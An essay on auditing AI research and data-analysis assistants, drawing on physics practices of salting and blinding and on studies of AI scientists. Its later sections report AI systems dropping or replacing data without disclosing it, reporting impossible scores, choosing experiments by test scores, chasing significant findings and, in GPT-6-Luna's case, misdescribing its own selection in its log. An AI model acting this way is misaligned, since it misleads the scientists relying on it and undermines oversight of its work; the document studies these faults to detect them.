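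An auditor can test an assistant that analyses data by planting a dataset that contradicts what the scientist expects. For example, the auditor could copy the data from a trial of a drug that should lower blood pressure, then add the same amount to every treated patient's reading, enough to make the drug appear harmful. The copy keeps all the noise and oddities of the original, much as CDMSlite's fakes kept the detector's real noise. If the assistant still reports a benefit, or finds reasons to call the result inconclusive, it is probably following the expectation rather than the data. The auditor could also put the altered copy in a folder with several trials that favour the drug and check whether the assistant mentions the altered one.

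Miao and colleagues' test with shuffled immigration figures worked in much the same way, except that the right answer was no effect.

Planted hypotheses could show how many good ideas a system such as Co-Scientist ranks too low. A laboratory could take ten hypotheses that its unpublished results have confirmed, mix them with 990 that the system has generated, and count how many reach the top 30. If two do, the ranking is probably better than chance, since a random ordering would put two or more there only about 3% of the time. But the system would still have missed eight of the ten good ideas. The laboratory should also plant hypotheses that failed, in case the system ranks anything written by an expert highly.

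The results have to be unpublished because a published finding may be in the language model's training data. Penadés's test of Co-Scientist met this condition. But Co-Scientist had to produce the explanation itself, so the test covered generating ideas as well as ranking them. It was also only a single case.

### Believable fakes and clean archives

Baxter and colleagues say the main drawback of salting is that believable fakes are hard to make. A fake that is too clean will pass too easily and make the filter look better than it is, while one with an obvious flaw will make it look worse. Abstracts written by a language model are especially risky because an AI filter may favour them, much as AI judges favoured AI-written hypotheses. CDMSlite built its fakes from real material and had an expert inspect them, which would work here too.

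Planted signals can also lack the feature that causes a fault. If CMS had planted pulses in its calorimeter data during 2016 and 2017, the pulses would probably have had the correct timing, and the trigger would have handled them properly. To reveal prefiring, somebody would have had to plant slightly early pulses, which would have required already suspecting the fault.

LIGO's injections were less secret than the envelope suggests. The detectors recorded every injection among some 200,000 channels of data, and analysts could have looked them up but were trusted not to. LUX's method, in which an outsider held the list, is a better model for testing an AI agent, which might open a file of answers while looking for something else. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so they may treat planted items differently from ordinary ones.

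If an auditor posted a fake paper on a public server, other scientists might cite it and developers might train new models on it long after the audit had ended. Katsavounidis suggests avoiding the same problem in a network of neutrino detectors by adding fake signals in software after each detector has archived its data, so that the permanent record stays clean. An auditor could similarly plant papers in a private copy of a database, or add them to the results that a search tool returns to the agent. Adding them to the results would test how the agent chooses among papers, but not whether its search would have found them. Held-out real papers are a safer way to test the search, since they are already in the literature.

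## Hiding the answer from analysts and from models

Salting is one form of blinding, which means hiding a result, or information that could sway it, until the analysts have settled on their method. Physicists blind their analyses because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they see an answer they expected.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Oser (2010) points out in *Blind Analyses* that physicists, like other analysts, look for bugs when a result is strange but may not when it agrees with the prediction. Over many measurements, this habit removes errors that push results away from the expected value and leaves those that push results towards it.

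Knowing the expected answer may have misled Albert Einstein. In 1915, he and Wander de Haas magnetised an iron cylinder and measured how much it twisted, to find the ratio between its magnetism and its rotation. In suitable units their theory predicted 1, and they measured 1.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2, which differs from their result by nearly ten times the stated uncertainty. According to Oser, Einstein and de Haas knew about stray magnetic fields and other difficulties, but thought they had these under control once the result matched the theory.

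Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in longer series of measurements in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. Four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres a second too low. A later review of their errors suggested that an investigator searches for mistakes only until the result is close to the accepted value.

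Klein and Roodman also collected measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each one with the average that physicists accepted at the time and with the modern value. To calculate χ² (chi-squared), they divided each measurement's distance from the reference value by its stated uncertainty, squared the results and added them up. If the uncertainties were right and the measurements independent, χ² around the true values should have been about 82. It was 249.7 around the modern values and 131.2 around the older averages, so the measurements were closer to the averages accepted at the time.

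Bias is only one possible explanation. Experimenters who used similar equipment could have shared an undetected error, and Klein and Roodman acknowledge that they chose which four quantities to study. Even the total of 131.2 is well above the 83 they would expect if the older averages had been exactly right. If experimenters had simply steered towards the accepted value, the total would probably have been below 83.

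In another case, measurements agreed suspiciously well. Roodman points out in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that a set comparing the lifetimes of B mesons had a χ² of 4.5, where about 13 was expected. A value that low would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. But Junk and Lyons (2021) note in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that physicists who overstate their uncertainties out of caution will also produce a χ² that is too small.

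### Alvarez and the free quarks

The most famous case concerns quarks, which carry one-third or two-thirds of an electron's charge but never seem to occur on their own. In the early 1980s, William Fairbank and colleagues levitated small niobium spheres in a magnetic field and reported that some had a charge of plus or minus one-third. Lyons (2016) recounts in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* that the particle physicist Luis Alvarez noticed how many decisions the team had made to reach this result, including making several corrections to the raw data and choosing which experimental runs to accept.

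Alvarez suggested adding an unknown random number to each measured charge, so that nobody could tell whether a correction moved a sphere towards or away from one-third. Oser reports that the team tried this on new data, and when they subtracted the random numbers at the end, the charges no longer clustered at one-third. Lyons says only that the group published no further results on free quarks.

The episode suggests that bias produced the first result, but doesn't prove it. The blind analysis used new data, so an equipment fault that had since disappeared would also explain the change. A stronger test would have been to give the original data, with random numbers added, to people who had not seen the data.

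### Ways to hide an answer

When physicists know where a signal should appear, they can hide that region from themselves while they choose their selection rules. Around 1990, the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which the Standard Model was not expected to allow. The two particles would have a combined mass near 498 MeV and little sideways momentum. The team drew a box around those values and agreed not to look at events inside it. They tuned their selection rules on events outside the box, then looked inside and found nothing. In a search for such rare events, one or two events can decide the result, and a physicist who examines an unwelcome event closely can nearly always find an oddity that would justify removing it.

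A precise measurement has no such region to hide, so physicists hide the number instead. KTeV, an experiment that measured a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, had its software report

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + *C*

where the computer chose the sign and the constant *C* at random and kept both secret. The analysts could see how much a correction changed the result, but the unknown sign kept them from seeing whether the result went up or down. They had to reveal the sign early to finish evaluating their uncertainties, but they removed the constant only a week before announcing the result.

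Physicists can also put the offset in the equipment. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how quickly a muon's spin rotates in a magnetic field. According to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the experiment's master clock ran at a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz instead of the nominal 40 MHz. That range is about 400 times as wide as the final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, so nobody could work out the answer without knowing the exact frequency.

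Five analysis teams also had separate secret offsets in their software, so they could not adjust their work to match one another. They switched to a common offset only after finishing and reviewing their analyses. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) reports that comparing the results exposed minor problems in two of seven analyses. Fixing these problems, while the clock frequency was still secret, moved the results by a few parts per billion.

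A third method is to develop the analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Oser describes a team that thought it had found a new particle in collisions between heavy ions. In 1996 the team published a test in which it divided new data this way, and the signal did not hold up in the hidden part. LIGO used 10% of its data to tune a search for bursts of gravitational waves, then left that 10% out of the final result because the tuning could have favoured chance features in it.

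The open part of the data has to be large enough to reveal problems. If physicists find no background events in a 10% sample, the true average for that sample could still be as high as about three at 95% confidence, which would mean about 27 in the other 90%. A larger sample would reveal problems more reliably but leave less data for the blind result.

### Whether blinding is worth the trouble

Some physicists doubt that blinding is necessary. They argue that the historical evidence for bias is weak, and that hiding the answer makes it harder to find faults and surprises.

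The objection about history is largely fair. Klein and Roodman themselves call the evidence circumstantial, and each of their examples has another plausible explanation. The objection about faults is also partly fair, because a strange answer is often the first sign that something is broken.

Klein and Roodman take the risk of missing surprises seriously. They quote the physicist Burton Richter, who was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had found that it made up at most about one in a million decays, so Richter's team concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that an experiment at CERN had seen the decay about 100 times more often than that limit allowed. Richter looked at the part of the data where the signal should be and found it immediately, so in effect the team "could have seen it on the first day" if they had looked there.

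Defenders of blinding reply that strong historical evidence isn't needed to justify it, because it is easy to show how bias arises. Oser describes a simulated analysis of about 2,500 background events with no signal. An imaginary student applies ten selection rules, each with a threshold that could reasonably be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, and picks the values that make a signal look strongest. In 1,000 simulated data sets, this tuning raised the chance of a 3-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

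Klein and Roodman show with a formula why such small choices matter. Suppose that each of ten rules should keep 90% of events but, because of tuning, keeps 1% more than that in the signal region. The apparent significance is then

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

or slightly more than 3 sigma from a bias that would be almost invisible in any single rule.

An impossible value is clearly evidence that a measurement is wrong. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) therefore overstates the defenders' reply about faults when it argues that hiding a measurement's value does no harm because the value contains no information about its correctness. A plausible value contains much less information about correctness, as the Einstein–de Haas measurement shows, and people tend to stop checking when they get a plausible value. Oser recommends listing every check that an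 absurd answer would prompt, then carrying out all of them before looking at the answer.

Blinding helped physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland find a mistake in their analysis code. They were looking for an electric dipole moment in the neutron, a slight separation of positive and negative charge inside it. Every earlier measurement had been consistent with zero. In *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI*, Ayres, Ban and colleagues (2019) explain how they created a fake dipole moment by changing the recorded spin of a few neutrons. Changing about three out of 15,000 in each measurement cycle was enough to fake a value of 10 × 10⁻²⁶ e·cm. They found the mistake when they tested an early version of the analysis on data with a known fake value. With a true value near zero, an analysis that got the sign wrong would have looked fine.

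Each of the experiment's two analysis teams worked with a common offset plus one of its own. The table lists their results at each stage, in units of 10⁻²⁶ e·cm.

| Stage | Western team | Eastern team |
|---|---|---|
| Both offsets in place | 15.39 | 3.80 |
| Separate offsets removed | 5.97 | 6.15 |
| Original data | −0.02 | 0.16 |

The statistical uncertainty was about 1.07, so the teams agreed closely, but they could not have known that they agreed while making their choices. The offsets could not damage the final result because the physicists altered only a copy of the data and ran the finished analyses on the hidden originals.

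Oser also argues that independent teams are a poor substitute for blinding. A second team that can see the first team's wrong answer may stop checking as soon as it gets the same answer.

Defenders answer the problem of surprises in part by noting that the best schemes hide only the final number, and that a team that examines a small part of its data without restrictions would have noticed a signal as large as the one Richter missed. A small signal in an unexpected place is harder to notice. Roodman points out that physicists searching for a new particle of unknown mass don't know where to put a hidden box, although such searches may be especially vulnerable to bias.

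The drawbacks of blinding therefore depend on the experiment. For a precise measurement, a secret offset is easy to apply and hides little that the analysts need, so even weak evidence of bias justifies it. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) describes blinding as especially important for quantities that physicists already disagree about. For an open-ended search, blinding can hide useful information, so the case for it is weaker. Blinding also takes time, and Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that some scientists consider time spent on fake data a waste.

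### Changing the rules after unblinding

LUX added two selection rules after removing its salt, an example of what physicists do when a blind analysis turns out to have missed something.

Blinding doesn't oblige anyone to publish a result they know is wrong. According to Lyons, the unwritten rule is to change nothing after unblinding unless people would think you stupid not to. Lyons gives the example of a dark matter search in which every candidate appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

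Klein and Roodman add that nobody should adjust the selection rules to keep or reject individual events. This matters for an experiment like LUX, which found no dark matter and reported an upper limit on how often WIMPs interact. Removing events that look like a signal usually makes such a limit stricter, so a team that looks for reasons to remove them can report a stricter limit than the data justify.

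LUX had good protection against this. Because the team had tuned both rules on calibration data, the thresholds did not depend on which events it wanted to remove. Akerib and colleagues also disclosed that they had developed both rules after unblinding. But calibration data can't show whether the team would have looked as hard for flaws in events that didn't resemble WIMPs.

Oser also advises teams to write down in advance which checks they will make after unblinding and what they might do about the results. If a team then changes something, it should publish both the original blind answer and the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the change mattered. It should also make clear that the corrected answer isn't blind.

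An AI analyst could follow the same procedure. If it finds a real mistake after seeing its result, it should fix the error, but the log should contain both results and the reason for the change. A scientist who sees only the corrected result can't tell a necessary repair from one the analyst looked for because the first answer was unwelcome.

### Hiding names from a language model

Both expectations about the result and information memorized in training can bias a language model. When a model ranks genes from a table of measurements, it may also draw on the thousands of papers about famous genes in its training data. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much this affects the ranking.

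The method replaces each gene's name with a code, such as Gene_088, and uses the same code wherever that gene appears. It then shuffles the rows and gives the table to the model in a fresh session. A second session gets the same table with the real names. If the model used only the data, the two rankings should be about the same, so the difference between them is a rough measure of how much the model relied on memory.

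Cuccarese tested this on possible drug targets for four cancers. For each cancer, a scoring program chose 100 genes, and Anthropic's Claude picked and ranked the best 20. Claude saw a table with seven numbers for each gene, such as how often it is mutated in that cancer, and was told to use only those numbers.

| Cancer | Genes on both top-20 lists | Genes replaced when names were hidden | Approved drug targets found, with or without names |
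|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal cancer (one type) | 18 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 | 5 | 3 of 3 |

On average, hiding the names changed 16% of the list. Famous genes often ranked higher when their names were shown. In glioblastoma, the well-known gene PTEN was 15th without its name and third with it, while the obscure DPP8 fell from third to ninth. In colorectal cancer, KRAS rose from fifth to first, and Claude justified this by citing its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table contained nothing about those drugs.

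Claude was right about KRAS, since drugs that target it exist. Cuccarese therefore claims only that scientists should know which kind of ranking they have, not that the blinded rankings are better. A scientist choosing a safe target might want the model's memory included, but one looking for overlooked genes would not, because the memory favours well-studied genes.

Claude found all the approved targets whether or not the names were hidden, but this is a fairly easy test. There were only 11 across the four cancers, and the scoring program had evolved to give approved targets high scores, so the targets that reached Claude were likely to have strong numbers.

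Cuccarese ran a second test on shares, asking a model to choose the 20 best-value investments from about 500 large American companies. The table gave measures such as price relative to earnings, adjusted for each company's industry. In five runs with different random seeds, seven of the 20 choices changed on average when the model could see the companies' ticker symbols. The health insurers Elevance and Cigna each ranked higher with their symbols visible in four of the five runs.

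Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. The cancer test used a single run of each kind, so some of the replaced genes may reflect chance rather than memory. Repeating the named version several times would show how much the list changes when nothing is hidden. The share test's five runs estimate how much the difference varies, but they don't compare repeated runs of the named version with each other either.

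The method can also underestimate the effect of memory, because the data may be enough to identify the gene. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, and the blinded table gave Gene_088 a frequency of 42.1%. One of the explanations for Gene_088 mentions mutations in a "GTPase domain", although none of the seven numbers describes parts of a protein. Claude may have recognised KRAS without its name. If so, both rankings used memory, and comparing them would miss some of memory's effect. Rounding the numbers or grouping them into ranges would make recognition harder, but would also discard some of the evidence.

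Names sometimes contain information that the model needs. A chemical name can describe a molecule's structure, and a drug name ending in "-mab" indicates an antibody. Cuccarese also considers the method counterproductive for tasks meant to use a model's knowledge, such as summarising literature or proposing hypotheses. The method is best suited to ranking items from a table.

### Blinding after an earlier filter

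Klein and Roodman write that blinding solves "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations. It doesn't correct a bias in the trigger or the equipment. If CMS had run a perfectly blind search on its 2016 and 2017 data, prefiring would still have removed the same events.

The same is true of a literature search. Suppose an assistant returns 15 studies for a claim and 10 against it from an evenly divided literature. A reader who doesn't know which side each study supports can grade the studies' quality without favouritism, but will still find a 60 to 40 split after seeing the labels. Blinding might even make matters worse if it gives people more confidence in the result.

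Cuccarese's cancer test also had an earlier filter, a scoring program that reduced about 20,000 genes to 100 before Claude ranked any of them. The program received no gene names, but it had evolved through a competition to rank the targets of approved drugs above other genes. It could have dropped a promising gene with an unusual pattern of measurements, and hiding names from Claude would not recover that gene. To protect the whole process, scientists would have to blind the first filter as well and check what it was rewarded for keeping.

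### What to hide from an AI filter

The easiest thing to hide from an AI filter is the scientist's favoured hypothesis. A scientist can ask what is known about vitamin D and depression instead of for evidence that vitamin D prevents depression. This is a sensible precaution because agents given a prior belief have sometimes leaned towards it, and for a broad question it should reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss is greater when the hypothesis is very specific, because an assistant that doesn't know which mechanism the scientist has in mind may search in the wrong place. In that case, the scientist could give one assistant the hypothesis and another the opposite hypothesis, then combine their results.

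The sponsor, authors and journal of each study are also fairly easy to remove. Removing them is safer than telling a model to ignore them, since the models Song and colleagues tested on shopping sites kept their preferences even when told the site was irrelevant to the price. But a trial paid for by a drug's manufacturer may deserve extra scrutiny, which a filter can't apply if the sponsor is hidden. One solution is to hide the sponsor while the assistant selects studies for relevance, then restore it when someone judges how far to trust them.

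The direction of each study's result is the most useful thing to hide and the hardest. A screening model could read an abstract that describes the patients, treatment and measurements but not whether the treatment worked. Someone has to prepare that version, probably with another model, which could delete too much or leave clues. If the abstract still ended with a call for research on other drugs, for example, a reader might guess that the trial had failed.

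Deleting results can also make relevant papers harder to recognise. Suppose again that a literature has 50 sound studies on each side, and that an assistant normally keeps 30% of the supporting ones and 20% of the opposing ones. If hiding the results lowers the first figure to 20% and leaves the second unchanged, the assistant returns 10 studies from each side instead of 15 and 10. The split now matches the literature, but overall recall falls from 25% to 20%. That loss would probably be acceptable to anyone estimating an average effect, but it might not be to someone looking for a rare side effect, because the only mention of it could be in the results hidden from the screening model.

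Scientists can measure how masking affects the assistant's recall before relying on a blinded filter. They could take a review that people have already screened, run the assistant on both the full and the masked abstracts, and compare its recall for studies on each side of the question. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The hidden information must also be inaccessible. Ayres and colleagues encrypted their offset and restricted access to the original data, partly because some people are tempted to open forbidden files just to prove that they can. An AI agent with web access could inadvertently unblind itself by searching for a sentence from a masked abstract and finding the original paper. A blinded filter should therefore work only from the prepared documents, with no access to the web or the table of codes.

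## Keeping records, repeating runs and comparing independent filters

To confirm that a blinded agent used only its prepared documents, an auditor needs a record of every file and web page it opened. Inverse weighting also requires logged selection probabilities, and CMS could measure its prefiring losses only because it had stored the trigger's decisions for neighbouring crossings.

### Four faults in AI scientists

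Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much records help. They tested The AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system for machine learning research, Agent Laboratory. Both systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The team had invented the task, so neither system could have memorised the answers. They looked for four faults: picking easy datasets, letting test data into training, reporting only flattering measures, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report.

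To test for the first fault, the team asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets. The AI Scientist-v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when given only the datasets' names, and 47% when also given the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory did not select by difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

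In 20 runs each, neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist-v2 trained on test data. But Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data or made up its own in two runs, and The AI Scientist-v2 did so in five. The finished papers didn't always mention this. The researchers had secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, yet three of The AI Scientist-v2's runs reported 100%.

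The team found no sign that either system picked measures because they were flattering. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which of two equally good measures the instructions listed first. With one listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs. With the other listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

The fourth fault, choosing among experiments by their test scores, was the most serious. It makes the winner look better than it is, which is why researchers set test data aside for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score, and then reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

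The team then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it.

| Fault | Faults caught, paper alone | Faults caught, with logs and code | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 87% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 83% | 45.5% | 80% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 76% | 49% | 73.5% |
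| Choosing by test score | 32% | 67% | 53.5% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code raised its overall accuracy to 74%. The gain could differ on real faults, because the team had to insert many of the faults by hand and edit the logs to match.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would catch about 78 of the 100 faulty projects in a set of 1,000 and wrongly flag 270 others. About 22% of its flags would be correct, which is good enough for choosing which projects a person should read closely, but not for rejecting a paper.

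### What a log has to contain

In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du, a medical researcher, describes finding an old conference abstract with precise results for a review that was under way. Du could not find the extraction sheet, the analysis code or the sources of the numbers. Nobody could check whether the figures were correct, so the team started again.

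A useful log needs at least four kinds of record:

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every query, with its date, database and number of results | Repeat the search and see which databases it never reached |
| Every rejected item, with its score and the rule that rejected it | Sample the rejects, most heavily near the threshold |
| Every analysis, including abandoned ones | Compare the reported result with the others |
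| The exact version of the model, with its prompts and settings | Rerun the filter without mixing versions |

Auditors most need records of the rejected items, which are also the records systems most often omit. For example, a filter might have a rule that mistakes full trial reports for duplicates of their abstracts. An auditor could find this error within an hour or so by reading a list of the 412 removed items and the document each one supposedly duplicated, but not from a log entry that reads "412 duplicates removed".

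Small checks on the numbers also help. Du compares the number of results a database displays with the number in the exported file, and records any database that the team could not search or has not yet searched. One recent search produced 9,643 records, or 5,032 after the team merged exact duplicates. The team put off screening because one database was still missing, even though the set looked complete.

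The software that runs the model should write the log, because the model's own account may leave things out. The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes did not mention that it had replaced the data, although the replacement was in its code. A model's stated reasons are even weaker evidence, since some companies show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### What the reporting rules ask for

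Systematic reviewers already report their searches under the PRISMA standard. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed an extension, PRISMA-trAIce, for reviews that use AI. Under it, reviewers should report each tool's name, version and developer, the full prompts or a detailed description of them, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. They should also report what share of the AI's output people checked, any tests of its performance, and separate counts of the records excluded by the AI and by people.

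PRISMA-trAIce is not an official standard, despite its name. In August 2026, the group that oversees PRISMA declined to endorse it, mainly because its developers wrote it without a formal process for reaching consensus (Moher, Page and colleagues, 2026, *PRISMA-trAIce*). The group agrees that PRISMA needs guidance on AI and is developing its own.

The joint statement from Cochrane and its three partner bodies, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), carries more weight because it sets out what they expect of their own authors. The four bodies ask authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. Authors must name the tool, its version and the dates of use, justify its use with evidence that it works for their particular review, and disclose its limitations and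 any interest they have in it. They should record the decision to use AI in the review's protocol, which they write before starting the review.

Neither document requires a list of the records the AI rejected. PRISMA-trAIce asks for the number of exclusions and a description of the output's format. Flemyng and colleagues want authors to publish prompts, outputs and code "wherever possible and practical". A review could therefore follow both and still give outsiders no way to sample the rejected records. Requiring authors to deposit a file of these records with their scores would fix this with little extra work.

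### Rerunning an agent to measure selection

Even a perfect log records only what an agent did with the data it had. To judge how much selection has distorted a p-value, an auditor also needs to know whether the agent would have reported the same analysis if its result had been weaker. A user can help investigate this by resetting the agent and rerunning it as often as needed, whereas a human analyst can't forget the data and start again.

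Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, turn this into a statistical correction. They first save the code for the analysis that the agent chose. They then draw many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the original size, and run the saved code on each one. Subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the original form a "favourable" group, and the others form a second group. A fresh agent with the original prompt then analyses some subsamples from each group, and the researchers count how often it picks the same analysis again. If *p* is the reported p-value, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the shares of reruns that pick the analysis in the favourable group and in the other group, then

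corrected *p* = *p a*₁ / [*p a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀]

When there is no real effect, a fraction *p* of datasets will look at least as favourable as the original by chance. The formula gives the corresponding fraction among only those datasets where the agent would have picked this analysis. If the agent picks it equally often whether or not a dataset looks that favourable, the formula returns *p*.

The three economists tried this on data from a famous 1994 study of fast-food restaurants, which compared New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, with Pennsylvania. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In the reruns, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The corrected p-value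 is

(0.025 × 0.126) / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043

or about 1.7 times the original. The economists call this ratio the selection multiplier. The corrected value is still below the conventional 0.05, but its upper confidence limit, which allows for the limited number of reruns, is 0.052.

The subsamples have to look like real data. Resampling with replacement, the more usual method, would repeat some rows, and the agents often reacted to unusual features of the data. In early trials, the agents also noticed when the sample size in the documentation didn't match the file, so the team had to edit the documentation for each rerun.

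The number of reruns needed depends on how predictable the agent is. With a simple selection rule that the economists had programmed, 25 reruns in each group gave the same verdict as the exact correction 96% of the time. The restaurant data took 3,000 reruns in all. On more open-ended tasks, an agent may almost never choose the same analysis twice. In one simulation with 640 reruns for each dataset, 19 of 99 original analyses never came up again, so the method could not estimate a correction for them.

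The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations of an effect that a test fixed in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it about half the time. Scientists who already know what they want to test should therefore fix the analysis in advance.

### Selection by different models

Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. They gave the data to four agents and asked each for a "compelling, defensible finding". A single test fixed in advance would be significant about 5% of the time.

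| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Of these, share that opened with no concrete reason for doubt | Selection multiplier on the restaurant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | not tested |

For GPT-6-Luna, the correction lowered the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

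Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the two tasks. With the restaurant data, it usually declined to lead with the most compelling result. In one run it explained that doing so would overstate the evidence after about 30 looks at the data. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data barely changed its multiplier. On the simulated trials, however, it reported a false finding about three-quarters of the time. A good result on one problem therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe to use on another.

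GPT-6-Luna gave a misleading account of its choices. While analysing survey data on immigration and support for welfare, it wrote in its log that running more regressions was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then picked one of six outcomes because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". In the reruns it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which gave a multiplier of 2.42. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained statistically significant.

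When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' persona experiment, an older Claude model again leaned towards the belief it had been assigned. GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not, so an auditor who tested only for political bias would have cleared GPT-6-Luna.

Some agents try to correct for their own searching, but their corrections are unreliable. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the restaurant data and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Across 200 further runs in which the economists had shuffled the treatment, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. A correction based on such a count depends heavily on how much the agent happened to search in that run. On the simulated trials, agents never returned the corrected p-value as their finding, even when the correction appeared later in the report.

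The method assumes that the agent's code works, that the agent accurately describes the analysis it chose, and that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. It tests only whether the choice of analysis depends on the results, so an agent that always uses the same badly flawed measure has a multiplier of exactly 1.

Repeated literature searches have the same limitation. An assistant might have an 80% chance of finding each of 50 relevant papers in any one run, and no chance of finding another 50. Three runs together would find about 99% of the first group and a fourth would add almost nothing, so the search would look complete even though half the relevant papers were missing. Finding the missing papers would require a filter that works differently.

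### Measuring one filter with another

Physicists often measure a trigger using events recorded by a different one, called the reference trigger. Suppose a missing-momentum trigger records 1,000 events in which full reconstruction finds an energetic muon. If the muon trigger also accepted 900 of them, its efficiency is about 90%. This method works with one muon per event, whereas tag-and-probe needs two. However, the reference trigger's decision must be unrelated to the muon trigger's. If the reference trigger tends to select events whose muons are easy to detect, the measured efficiency will be too high.

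The same calculation can estimate how many papers two literature searches have both missed. Suppose that an AI assistant finds 80 relevant papers, a separate search finds 70, and 56 papers are on both lists. The assistant found 56 of the other search's 70, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all relevant papers, there must be 100 in total:

estimated total = 80 × 70 / 56 = 100

Together the searches found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 papers, so about six are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

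Now suppose that there are still 100 relevant papers, but 15 of them are beyond the reach of both searches, perhaps because they are in a language that neither covers. The searches still find 80 and 70 papers, now from the remaining 85, and the expected overlap rises to about 66:

estimated total = 80 × 70 / 66 ≈ 85

The two lists now contain 84 different papers, so the estimated number missing is about one, but the real number is 16. The method in effect counts only the papers that at least one search could have found.

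The wrong estimate also looks more precise, because the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1 paper for an overlap of 66 and about 3 for an overlap of 56. Two filters can agree closely because both are thorough or because both miss the same papers, and we can't tell which from the three counts alone. If two searches specialise in different journals, they will overlap less than independent searches would, and the estimate will be too high instead.

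### How often models make the same mistakes

Two language models are convenient to use as a pair of filters, but they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

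Correlations between models' errors make it possible to work out how much a panel is worth. If every pair among *n* models has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as this number of independent models would:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when different small models made rough numerical estimates. By the formula, 30 such answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones. According to the paper, shared training text could cause this correlation, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key.

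Larger models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though newer versions have since replaced the ones it tested.

The 2026 paper reports an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

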